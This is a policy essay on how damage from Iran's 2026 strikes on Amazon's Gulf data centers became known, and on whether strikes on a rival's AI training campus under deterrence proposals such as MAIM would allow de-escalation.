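Iran hit several of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026, during the war that began on 28 February. These strikes are the best available evidence on whether anyone can hide or misrepresent damage to a data center. Customers in many countries are connected to a commercial data center all day and notice within minutes when it stops. By contrast, nobody outside Iran could find out what had survived in the tunnels at Isfahan after June 2025.

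These strikes are an imperfect guide to a clash between nuclear-armed rivals. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and it hit an American company's property in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, not on US territory. The targets were commercial cloud sites that rent out computing to banks, delivery apps and government departments, and were not dedicated to training large AI models. The strikes were also a small part of a large war, so no government had to decide whether to go to war over a data center. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that Emirati forces counted 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones fired at their country in the opening days.

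| Date in 2026 | Attack or disruption | What the parties said | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 March | Drones hit two sites in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | Amazon blames a power problem, then "objects", then drones | Customers report failures within about an hour. A satellite picture shows a changed roof |
| 24 March | New disruption in Bahrain | Amazon mentions "drone activity" | Customer reports |
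| 1–2 April | A fire in Bahrain, after which the whole region goes offline | Bahrain blames Iran for a fire at an unnamed company. Amazon declines to comment | Customer reports, then a leaked Amazon memo |
| 30 April | None reported | Amazon expects repairs to take several months | None |
| 18–24 July | Strikes at Askar and Zallaq in Bahrain | Iran says it destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure there | European satellite pictures show damage at both places |
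| 15 September | None reported | Amazon says it cannot restore data in Bahrain or in one part of its UAE operation | A customer still lists Bahrain as down six days later |

### From "objects" to drones

At about 4.30 p.m. local time on 1 March, something struck a data center in the UAE run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026) reproduces the notices from AWS's public status page. At 5.19 p.m. AWS attributed the trouble to a localized power issue. At 9.41 p.m. it said that "objects" had struck the building, "creating sparks and fire", and that the fire department had shut off the power. It expected to restore connections within several hours.

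Amazon may not have known much more than that. The fire department had not let it turn the power back on, and with so many missiles and drones in the air, the "objects" could have been debris from interceptions by Emirati air defences. But the wording was also convenient. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* noted that the company had not disclosed what the objects were, and when 404 Media asked whether Iran had caused the outage, Amazon referred it to the status page.

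Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported this about 40 hours after the first strike. The company listed structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires, according to CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers*.

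### Why the damage could not stay secret

Amazon's cloud regions in the UAE and Bahrain each have three availability zones, which are groups of data centers with their own power and network connections. If one zone fails, customers who run their software in several zones can keep using the others.

Many of those customers sell online services of their own, so they keep public logs of outages for their users. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, keeps one such log, *AWS* (2026). It dates the start of the UAE outage to 4.25 p.m. local time, within minutes of the time Amazon later gave for the strike. Snowflake posted its first notice just over an hour after the outage began. The software company Kong posted sooner. Its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) opens with a report of rising errors at 5.08 p.m., eleven minutes before Amazon's notice blaming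 the power.

On the afternoon of 2 March, nearly 17 hours before Bloomberg reported Amazon's confirmation, Kong told its users that there was "significant physical infrastructure damage" in both the UAE and Bahrain. It did so because it needed to explain to paying customers why its product did not work and why the repair would be slow.

Amazon was in a similar position because it wanted customers to move their data out of the region quickly, and it could hardly urge them to do so without admitting that something serious had happened. India's air force could stay silent for days after it lost jets in May 2025 because it had nobody to warn. A cloud company that did the same would leave its customers' data at risk.

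These logs show that a zone failed and when, but not why, because a broken transformer and a missile produce the same errors. On the evening of 2 March, Snowflake was still describing the problem as a power outage. Identifying the cause requires other evidence, and in this case the missiles over Dubai made it fairly easy to guess.

Amazon soon reduced what it published. The software company Red Hat's log, *AWS Outage* (2026), records on 4 March that AWS would from then on send its updates directly to affected customers. This made the repairs harder for outsiders to follow, but customers could still report publicly that their services were down.

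### Bahrain goes offline

At first, the damage looked limited. Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* that two of the three UAE zones were significantly impaired, while Bahrain had lost only one. So Kong spent 2 March moving its services to the two Bahrain zones that still worked.

That refuge lasted a month. On 24 March the software company Elastic noticed a new disruption, recorded in its *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson attributed it to "drone activity" in the area, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. On 1 April a fire broke out at another site. Bahrain's Interior Ministry blamed "the Iranian aggression" but described the site only as "a facility of a company", and Amazon declined to comment on any specific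 strike (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). The Financial Times identified the company as Amazon.

Amazon's customers again gave the clearest account of the disruption. Elastic stopped letting its users set up new systems in Bahrain. On 2 April Kong announced an indefinite outage, citing the "operational loss of AWS datacenters in the region".

Amazon's public statement at about this time was vaguer than its statement of early March, although the situation was worse. Amazon said that the Bahrain region had been "disrupted as a result of the ongoing conflict" and mentioned neither a strike nor any damage. On 3 April, *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quoted a much blunter internal memo. One zone in each country was "hard down", and Amazon had no date for a return to normal. It had told its employees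 to give both regions low priority.

Amazon's vagueness in April did not hide much for long. Within two days of the fire, anyone who looked could learn that the Bahrain region was unusable and that Amazon did not know when it would recover, though not what was left inside the buildings.

On 30 April Amazon said restoring both regions would take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026)). It suspended billing for customers there and urged them to restore what they could from backups kept elsewhere, according to heise online's *After drone attack*.

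### The July claim

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July after an alleged Iranian attack on three ships. On 21 July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's military that runs its missiles, announced a cruise-missile strike on what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" it in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran (W.Media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026).

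This time, customers did not complain in large numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, the strike had no apparent effect on Amazon's services because the company had long since moved its customers elsewhere. Amazon's status page still listed the Bahrain region as unavailable, as it had before the strike.

In March, outages quickly gave the public evidence of the strikes because the data centers were in use when the drones arrived. A strike on a data center that is already offline causes no new outage. By July, Iran's military said it had destroyed something, the owner said nothing, and outsiders needed a picture to check the claim, much as they did with India's claim about the school near Balakot.

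ICT Business reports that images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European science satellites whose images are free to everyone, showed damage at two places in Bahrain, Zallaq and Askar. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, runs the Askar site, which hosts Amazon's equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had already given their own pictures of the two sites to Tasnim, an Iranian news agency. The conflict monitor ACLED dated the strikes on Askar to 18 and 21 July and the one on Zallaq to 24 July.

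The European images are good evidence that Iran hit both sites, since they do not come from either side. They are much weaker evidence for the claim that the sites were "destroyed". Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres across, against half a metre for the best pictures of the school near Balakot, and the images cannot show the equipment under the roofs. It is also unclear how much a strike in July could still have achieved, because Amazon had been telling customers to leave Bahrain since March.

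### A changed roof and a lost zone

The mismatch between pictures and damage had appeared at the start. On 3 March the satellite-analysis company SynMax published a comparison of images, with 3-metre pixels, from before and after the first strikes. According to SynMax's *Ground Truth* (2026), the roof of an Amazon data center in the UAE's Khalifa Industrial Zone had visibly changed. The analysts saw no change at the other data centers they checked in the UAE and Bahrain. They concluded that the Khalifa building was "certainly not 'scorched to the ground'" and that any damage too small to see was probably manageable. They called visual confirmation "the most reliable metric for determining actual operational downtime".

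SynMax's pictures turned out to be a poor guide to downtime. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore the resources and data held only in one UAE zone, mec1-az2, or only in Bahrain (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). "Objects" had started the 1 March fire in mec1-az2. SynMax did not identify its building by zone, so the changed roof may have belonged to a different one. But anyone relying on its pictures in March would have expected a repair job, and Kong's log would have been a more accurate guide.

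Part of the explanation is that the costly damage was not visible from above. *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, describes an internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider. According to the document, a direct hit at the worst-damaged site disabled 14 server racks and affected five more. Water from the firefighting got into the building, and the cooling failed. A second site suffered an indirect hit and a small fire. Nineteen racks is not many, and the water and the loss of cooling could easily have done more harm than the direct hit.

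The document also conflicts with Amazon's public statement in March, which reported two direct hits in the UAE rather than one. Nobody seems to have explained the difference. If Amazon's own accounts differ on how many of its buildings drones struck, outsiders had little chance of establishing anything more detailed.

The other part of the explanation is the design of the cloud. On 3 March an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) described the disruption as localized and limited, and quoted Mike Chapple, an IT professor, as saying that Amazon generally builds its services so that losing one data center hardly matters. He described the design fairly, but it assumes that the other availability zones survive, and Iran had damaged more than one. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, argues that this is why the normal backup arrangements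 failed. In September Amazon conceded that the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

### What took months to learn

Amazon's public estimates of the repair time grew. On 1 March it expected repairs to take several hours, and on 2 March at least a day. Later that day it called the recovery "prolonged". At the end of April it expected several months. In September it gave up on recovering Bahrain's data, saying it had exhausted every option. BOL News' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* notes that the September announcement was Amazon's first public update since April.

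It is still unclear how much equipment Iran destroyed. Amazon's September notices are about data and access, and a company can lose access to data on machines that are partly intact. Amazon's promise to replace "the affected infrastructure" in the UAE suggests that much of the hardware there is beyond repair, but the company has not published a count of destroyed equipment.

It is also unclear which strike did the damage in Bahrain, and Amazon has not said. The candidates include the near miss at the start of March, the disruption on 24 March, the fire on 1 April and the strikes of July. In late April Amazon still thought it could restore the region, but by September it knew it could not. The July strikes came between those dates, so they may have destroyed damaged equipment that engineers could otherwise have saved. It is equally possible that the data was already lost in April and that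 Amazon established this only after a long inspection.

The UAE case is slightly clearer because the zone it lost was the first one hit, though even there the damage seems to have spread. Amazon said on 1 March that the other zones were working normally, but its September notice, which the monitoring service StatusGator relayed, listed all three zones as affected.

The harm to customers did not depend only on the damage to the buildings. Careem, a Gulf ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight and announced the next day that it had fully recovered. Amazon says that most customers in Bahrain had left before the region went offline in April. The same strike could therefore leave Amazon without a data center, one customer with a night of extra work and another without its records, and all three could truthfully describe it in very different terms.

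### Restrictions on satellite pictures

Outsiders might have learned more from sharp, recent satellite images, but for most of the spring they could not buy them. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reconstructs the restrictions that Planet Labs imposed. The company's pictures had helped to check India's claims in 2019.

| Date | What Planet Labs did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Held back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for four days |
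| 11 March | Extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran |
| 4 April | Withheld images of the region indefinitely, reaching back to about 9 March |

Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target American and allied forces. In April, it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the region. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended. Vantor, a competitor, said it had received no explicit request from Washington, but its occasional releases of Gulf images had already stopped in March.

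American law allowed the government to order the companies to withhold images, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power, and according to Planet, it asked the companies to withhold images voluntarily instead.

Several specialists doubted the official reason. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," said Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who guessed that the likelier motive was embarrassment over what earlier pictures had revealed. Iran also had its own sources of imagery. Benjamin Strick, who investigates conflicts using public evidence, said the blackout removed independent checks "exactly when it matters most", in the first one to three days after a strike.

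The 1 March strikes on Amazon's sites came before the restrictions, so SynMax could publish its comparison two days later. The strikes of late March and early April came while the restrictions were in force. By July, the useful images were coming from European satellites that Washington does not control.

The restrictions on satellite images seem to have hidden more at military bases than at data centers. The Washington Post had to count the damage at American bases in the region by checking images released by Iran against older Planet pictures and coarser European ones. It found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites, far more than anyone had acknowledged. The data center failures were already public because data centers, unlike radar stations, have paying customers who post notices when service stops. For those sites, the blackout only made people less sure how bad the damage was.

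### How each side told it

Iran's Revolutionary Guards openly said they had hit the Bahrain facility because Amazon supported the American military, and that such sites served the enemy's military and intelligence work. At the end of March they published a list of 18 companies they accused of helping to plan and monitor targets for American strikes (Capacity).

For months Iran had no proof of its account of the damage, until Amazon supplied it in a notice. On 16 September, *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presented the notice as evidence that the strikes had destroyed the infrastructure.

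Other Iranian outlets claimed more than had happened, even though they had a real and confirmed success to point to. A Tasnim report carried in Turkish by ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* says that Iran wrecked all three of Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and that work has completely stopped on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which is to serve OpenAI among others. Amazon's notice supports neither claim. It says that damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone, and it does not mention the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE is considering a new plan for the campus that would spread it across the country, put some buildings underground and add interceptors against drones and missiles. As of late October, there had been no broad stoppage of work on the Gulf's big AI building projects, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on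 AI infrastructure* (2026).

The Gulf governments acknowledged the attacks but disclosed little about what was hit. The UAE published daily counts of incoming missiles and drones. Bahrain publicly accused Iran but did not name the company whose building was burning. CJR reports that governments across the Gulf detained dozens of residents and foreigners while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. The governments had a commercial motive for secrecy, since they were promoting the region to technology companies as a safe place to build.

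The US government's clearest influence on what the public knew was its reported request to the satellite companies. When US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, explained its strikes on Iran in July, it referred to Iranian attacks on American troops in Jordan, not to those on Amazon's data centers.

### Did anyone use the doubt to hold back?

There is no good evidence that vague public accounts of the strikes offered a face-saving exit. Amazon attributed the fire to "objects" for only about a day and a half. The United States was bombing Iran throughout that time, so it did not need to establish what had happened to a data center before deciding whether to respond. Bahrain's refusal to name the company offered no exit either, because the same statement blamed Iran.

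Iran had the best opportunity to use the uncertainty about the damage. On 21 July it announced that it had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain in retaliation for Darkhovin, and nobody could immediately contradict it. It could have declared its retaliation complete, but by ACLED's dates it fired on Zallaq three days later. Pakistan's leaders similarly did not stop on 7 May 2025, although they could credibly claim success.

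The closest thing to a face-saving exit in the later fighting did not involve data centers. In mid-November Central Command denied that Iran had hit one of its radars and said it had shot down two drones heading for Bahrain, with no injuries or damage (The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*). At about the same time, President Trump said he had held off on further strikes because Gulf allies had asked him to. The absence of damage may have made it easier for him to agree.

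The strikes are a weak test of the argument about unclear damage, because a single building rarely decides anything in a war this large. If Iran had struck the same sites in peacetime, the American and Emirati governments would have had to decide how to respond, and Amazon's wording on the first evening might have mattered a lot.

Iran also had a reason to want the damage to be clear. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and told governments and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to any AI or data company that helped attack Iran. "Assist them and face our enforcement," he wrote. Such a threat is more effective if investors know that Amazon lost a whole region. Amazon has promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

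## Would a strike on a rival's AI data centers leave an exit?

Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon were the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history, according to Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*. Those strikes came during an ongoing war. A strike on the campus where a nuclear-armed rival trains its most advanced AI would be a much graver decision because it could start a war. No state has done this, so any answer has to draw on published proposals, the physical features of such sites and the record of earlier clashes.

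### The proposal

The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and technology executive Alexandr Wang published it in 2025. They expect that a state close to building ASI on its own would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project, and argue that this prospect can deter states from trying.

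The sabotage would come in steps, known as an escalation ladder. A rival would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It would then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last step, physically attack data centers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the proposal against its critics. Advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. They write that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Since states can sabotage each other's projects anyway, Hendrycks and Khoja want them to make sabotage more predictable by telling each other what would provoke it. Their main example of a provocation is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human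 help.

They also distinguish MAIM from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts beforehand to stop a project it fears. They compare this to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote that in September 2025, five months before the second and much larger attack on Iran, so the comparison gives little reassurance that a strike would leave an exit.

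A strike under MAIM could be meant to punish or to disable. Hendrycks and Khoja write that when other communication has failed, an early escalation signals that a rival has crossed a line. An attacker sending that signal needs only to be seen attacking. But the escalation ladder is meant to prevent anyone from building ASI, so a state that has reached the top presumably wants to stop the project.

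### What the critics discuss

Most of the criticisms that Hendrycks and Khoja answer are about whether the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead, or that states could rely on retaliation and on knowing who had attacked them. David Abecassis argues that an attack would not hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. He also thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can see little of each other's AI development and that a sudden advance could surprise them.

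Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, worry about premature attacks based on bad intelligence. They add that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one that is attacked, because the programme is gone either way.

These arguments about escalation mostly concern how a clash would begin. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss how two states would stop fighting once a missile had hit a data center. Rehman's last objection does apply to stopping. If giving up the project is as bad as losing it to bombs, a government whose data center has just been bombed gains little by giving the project up, so the attacker has to offer something better.

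Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this question by proposing to limit the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods of AI development, such as the recursion. A victim could then repair its campus, keep serving customers and train ordinary models. It would have to give up only the method that alarmed its rival.

The debate has since widened. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the case for MAIM as three claims leading to two conclusions, and lists the energy supply for AI training among the likely targets. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want to deter AI-related conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks.

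### The CNAS report

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) brought the idea to newspapers. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States and China would do.

Bombing is a smaller part of the report than the headlines suggested. One of Stokes's nine recommendations is a practice exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington could step in to keep China from reaching AGI. Another is to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He lists physical attacks last and writes that they would be the most dangerous and "carry the most escalation risk".

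Stokes therefore ranks the options by how likely they are to cause a wider war. At an event in September, he said that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The intelligence that matters for an exit is what the attacker can learn after the strike. An exercise that ended with the order to attack would miss this problem, because players would not have to decide what to do on the third day, when the other side said that the damage was minor.

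In his summary, Stokes argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to ASI could probably dominate its rivals completely. They may not strictly disagree, since Stokes is discussing AGI and they are discussing ASI. But the difference matters for exits, because a leader who thinks like Stokes can tolerate a strike that only half worked, while one who thinks like Hendrycks and Khoja can't.

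Chinese state media has already condemned the suggestion of such strikes. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed. Beijing might describe a real strike to its public in the same terms, which would make it harder to treat the strike as a minor incident.

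### What outsiders could see

A large AI campus is hard to hide because it has long halls full of chips, rows of cooling equipment and at least one big electrical substation. Outsiders would know within hours that something had hit it, but they couldn't reliably tell from most of what they could observe how much the strike had delayed an AI project.

| Evidence | What outsiders could learn | What they still would not know |
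|---|---|---|
| Roofs and walls | Holes, scorch marks, collapsed sections | How many chips inside still work |
| Cooling equipment | Which units burned and, from thermal images, roughly which halls give off heat | What the running chips are computing |
| Substation | Burnt transformers, and later their replacements | Whether the campus has another source of power |
| Power draw | A sudden drop, which the grid operator notices at once | Whether operators shut down undamaged halls as a precaution |
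| Outages | Failures in online services that the campus runs | Whether a training run stopped too |
| Company statements | Repair estimates and financial losses | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Leaks | Internal memos and employees' accounts | Whether the leaker knows about the whole project |

Amazon's customers gave outsiders the best information about the strikes in the Gulf, because they noticed failures within minutes and reported them publicly. A training run has no outside customers, so the failure of a campus used only for training would cause no public outage. Even a campus that also runs chatbots may be able to move chatbot users to other sites before many of them complain.

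Four important facts would remain hidden, the first being how many chips survived. Smoke, water and lost cooling can ruin machines far from the impact, as the Gulf strikes suggested, but a hall can also look gutted when most of its racks are intact.

The second question is whether engineers had kept checkpoints elsewhere. A checkpoint is a file, so satellite images would not reveal a copy in another city. The same is true of the developer's finished models.

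The third is spare capacity, since a company may be able to move the run to another campus by taking chips away from less urgent work. From outside, the second campus looks as busy as before.

The fourth is the state of the training run when the missile arrived. It may have been two days from completion or two months behind schedule, or the engineers may already have decided it was a failure. Stokes adds a more basic difficulty, that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor observable. An attacker trying to prevent it might not know whether the strike had worked, even with a full inventory of the wreckage.

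The attacker may know more than the public does. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report finding that all the new American AI data centers are exposed to Chinese spying. An attacker with a spy or a software implant inside the company could learn about the checkpoints directly. But a strike might destroy that access or make the victim look for the spy or implant.

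### Disclosure in the United States and China

The United States would probably reveal more about a damaged campus than China would. Since 2023 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding it is material, though the attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds. That rule doesn't cover bombing, but a listed company that decides to write off a major asset generally has to report the decision within four business days too, with an estimate of the loss if it can make one.

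These duties do not apply to every developer, and one with no publicly traded shares can disclose much less. None of the rules requires a company to reveal how many days of training it has lost, which is what the attacker most wants to know. Outsiders would probably learn more from local reporters, former employees and lawsuits than from the filings.

China's government could hide much more from its own public. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. India said within a day that 20 of its soldiers had died. China gave no figure until February 2021, when it acknowledged four deaths, and a Chinese court later jailed a blogger who had questioned the number. After a strike, Beijing could censor footage of a burning data center and detain the people who filmed it.

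Censorship would not stop foreign satellites from photographing the damage. Some large Chinese technology companies are also listed in Hong Kong, where they must promptly disclose information that would move their share price. But the details would reach foreign investors and analysts more easily than the Chinese public.

These differences make it easier for one side to stop and harder for the other. If the United States strikes a Chinese campus, Beijing can tell its public almost anything, so it can easily back down. But Washington would have little reliable information about the damage, and so more reason to attack again. If China strikes an American campus, Beijing may learn enough from leaks to decide that the strike achieved its aim. The same leaks would make it harder for an American president to say that nothing important had happened.

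### One hall of a large campus

An example with invented numbers shows how many different claims a single picture could support. A campus uses 1,000 megawatts in ten halls, each with 50,000 chips. The whole campus is halfway through a 120-day training run, and engineers save a checkpoint every six hours. A missile hits one hall.

Let $W$ be the work that remained before the strike, measured in days of running the whole campus. Let $L$ be the finished work that engineers have to repeat because they lost checkpoints, $D$ the number of days before training restarts, and $r$ the computing power then available as a share of the original. The delay is

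$$T = D + \frac{W + L}{r} - W.$$

| Account of the damage | $D$ | $L$ | $r$ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hall is lost, and the other nine restart within a week | 7 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 14 days |
| The fire also damaged power and network equipment that several halls share | 45 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 71 days |
| Half the campus is unusable, repairs take six months, and every checkpoint is gone | 180 | 60 | 0.5 | 360 days |

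On the second day, satellite pictures show a hole in one roof and a campus that gives off no heat. All three accounts are consistent with these pictures. The attacker's leader can tell his public that the strike set the rival back a year, and the victim's leader can say that it caused a delay of only two weeks. The third account is true only if the engineers kept no copies elsewhere, which would be careless, but the public cannot rule it out.

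Suppose that by the tenth day nine halls are warm again. Even if the engineers lost every checkpoint and had to start from the beginning, the delay would now be only about 80 days, so the claim of a year's delay no longer fits the evidence. The attacker could say that the halls are doing other work, since heat shows only that chips are running, but he would then have to explain why the victim had diverted chips from its most urgent project.

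If the campus is still offline after 60 days, the attacker's claim to victory looks stronger, but the victim can still make its own. If the company moved the run to other sites within a week, at 80 percent of the original computing power, the delay is about 22 days.

| What outsiders see | Victim's claim of two or three weeks | Attacker's claim of a year |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2: one damaged roof, the whole campus cold | Fits | Fits |
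| Day 10: nine halls warm | Fits | Fits only if those halls are not working on the project |
| Day 60: the whole campus still cold | Fits only if the run moved elsewhere | Fits |

Both leaders can therefore use their claims in the first week, when they most urgently need to decide whether to stop or continue. Later evidence threatens the attacker's claim more than the victim's, because outsiders can see that a campus is working but can't see a model checkpoint stored in another city. After the strikes near Balakot and on Pakistan's airbases, each government could claim success simply because it had struck. An attacker who has publicly promised a year of delay can't do that so easily.

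The attacker's leader also has to decide what he believes himself. Say that his intelligence service gives the three accounts probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent. Let $V$ be what he loses if the rival finishes too soon, $q$ the chance of that after one strike, $q'$ the chance after a second strike, and $k$ the cost of striking again, including the risk of a wider war. He attacks again if

$$V(q - q') > k.$$

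His victory speech does not appear in the formula, because he can give it whether he stops or not.

If he needs a delay of at least two months, only the 14-day account is a failure, so $q$ is 0.3. With $V = 10$, $q' = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, another strike gains him 2, which is less than $k$, so he stops. If he needs six months, the 71-day account is a failure too, and $q$ rises to 0.8. If a second strike would cut this to 0.2, it gains him 6, which is more than $k$, so he attacks again even though the damage and the speech are the same.

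The size of $V$ can matter more than any of this, so whether a clash over AGI could end depends partly on what leaders believe AGI could do. A leader who believes that ASI would let his rival dominate the world might put $V$ at 100. Even if he needs only two months, a second strike is worth 20 to him, so he attacks. He stops only if $k$ is larger still, for example because the rival has begun to prepare its nuclear forces.

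### Why there might be no exit

After a missile strike on a large AI campus, the country that was hit would not be able to plausibly deny the attack or hide what the target was, which were the two quietest endings in the earlier cases. Pakistan could deny that Indian soldiers had crossed the Line of Control in 2016 because there was little to photograph. Syria could call its bombed reactor an unused military building because hardly anyone knew about it. But companies announce AI campuses in press releases, thousands of people work on building them, and a fire in one would be on the news that evening.

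The loss would also be large. If each chip in the example cost $40,000, the 50,000 chips in one hall would be worth $2 billion, not counting the building. The attacker would have hit a nuclear-armed state's territory and property that its government considers essential to its future. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned after the CNAS report that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers.

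As in the hypothetical airbase raid, a victim who plays down the damage also tells an attacker who meant to disable the target that the strike failed. The attacker cannot dismiss this as propaganda when the target is a data center, because checkpoints and spare chips make a quick recovery plausible.

MAIM could make this worse. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and ignores demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a leader whose data center has just been hit has good reason to promise to rebuild it stronger and better protected. Other states could then treat that promise, made to save face at home, as evidence for another strike.

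Time pressure could also close the exit. Abecassis fears a recursion that takes days or weeks. If the attacker believes that, he can't wait a month to see whether the data halls warm up again, and he may strike again before he knows what the first strike did. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. On their view, he could at least wait for better pictures, which would give diplomats time to work.

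### Why there might be one

A strike on a finished data center can kill very few people, because the halls hold mostly machines and the attacker could give a warning or choose a time when few staff were on duty. A strike on a campus under construction could kill many more, since thousands of workers may be on site. If a strike destroys chips but kills no one, the public may demand less retaliation. India's strikes in 2019 and 2025 both followed killings in Kashmir, and nobody has shown that voters would want the same response to a damaged building, however expensive.

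Few people could judge how important the damage was. Voters can understand a downed jet or a captured pilot, but not what it means to lose a tenth of a data center campus halfway through a training run, and experts on television would disagree about it. Each leader would therefore have wide latitude in describing the same damage.

The victim's claim of resilience would also be easier to believe than most wartime claims, since it would often be true. Developers keep copies of their work because machines fail regularly. The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would strengthen the claim. A leader who is confident that the project can survive has less need to avenge the attack.

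Resilience makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate, but it also makes the attacker harder to satisfy. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on why the attacker struck. If the strike was meant to warn, a resilient victim is nearly ideal, because it can absorb the warning and carry on. If the strike was meant to disable, resilience defeats its purpose, and the attacker must escalate or give up. Frelinger and Mueller hope that a state in that position will foresee this and not attack.

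The victim could also comply without admitting it. A company can pause a training run for its own reasons, such as a security review or concern about how the model behaves. A government could truthfully announce that the campus will soon be back in service, then reopen it in public view while quietly leaving the disputed project suspended. The attacker would need a way to confirm the suspension, but it might accept private evidence that it could never show to anyone else.

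An exit looks likely after a strike meant to punish, as long as few people die. After a strike meant to disable the project, a pause is more likely. Both governments could describe the first night as a success, but the attacker would not know whether the project had stopped, much as nobody outside Iran could account for its uranium after the June 2025 strikes. The pause that followed those strikes lasted eight months. A pause after a strike on an AI project could be much shorter, because the project may need only weeks to recover.

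### Sabotage that looks like an accident

Covert sabotage avoids many of these problems because there may be no public event to explain. Large training runs often break down even without interference. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. If a saboteur corrupted some data or damaged a few machines, the harm could pass for ordinary failures for some time.

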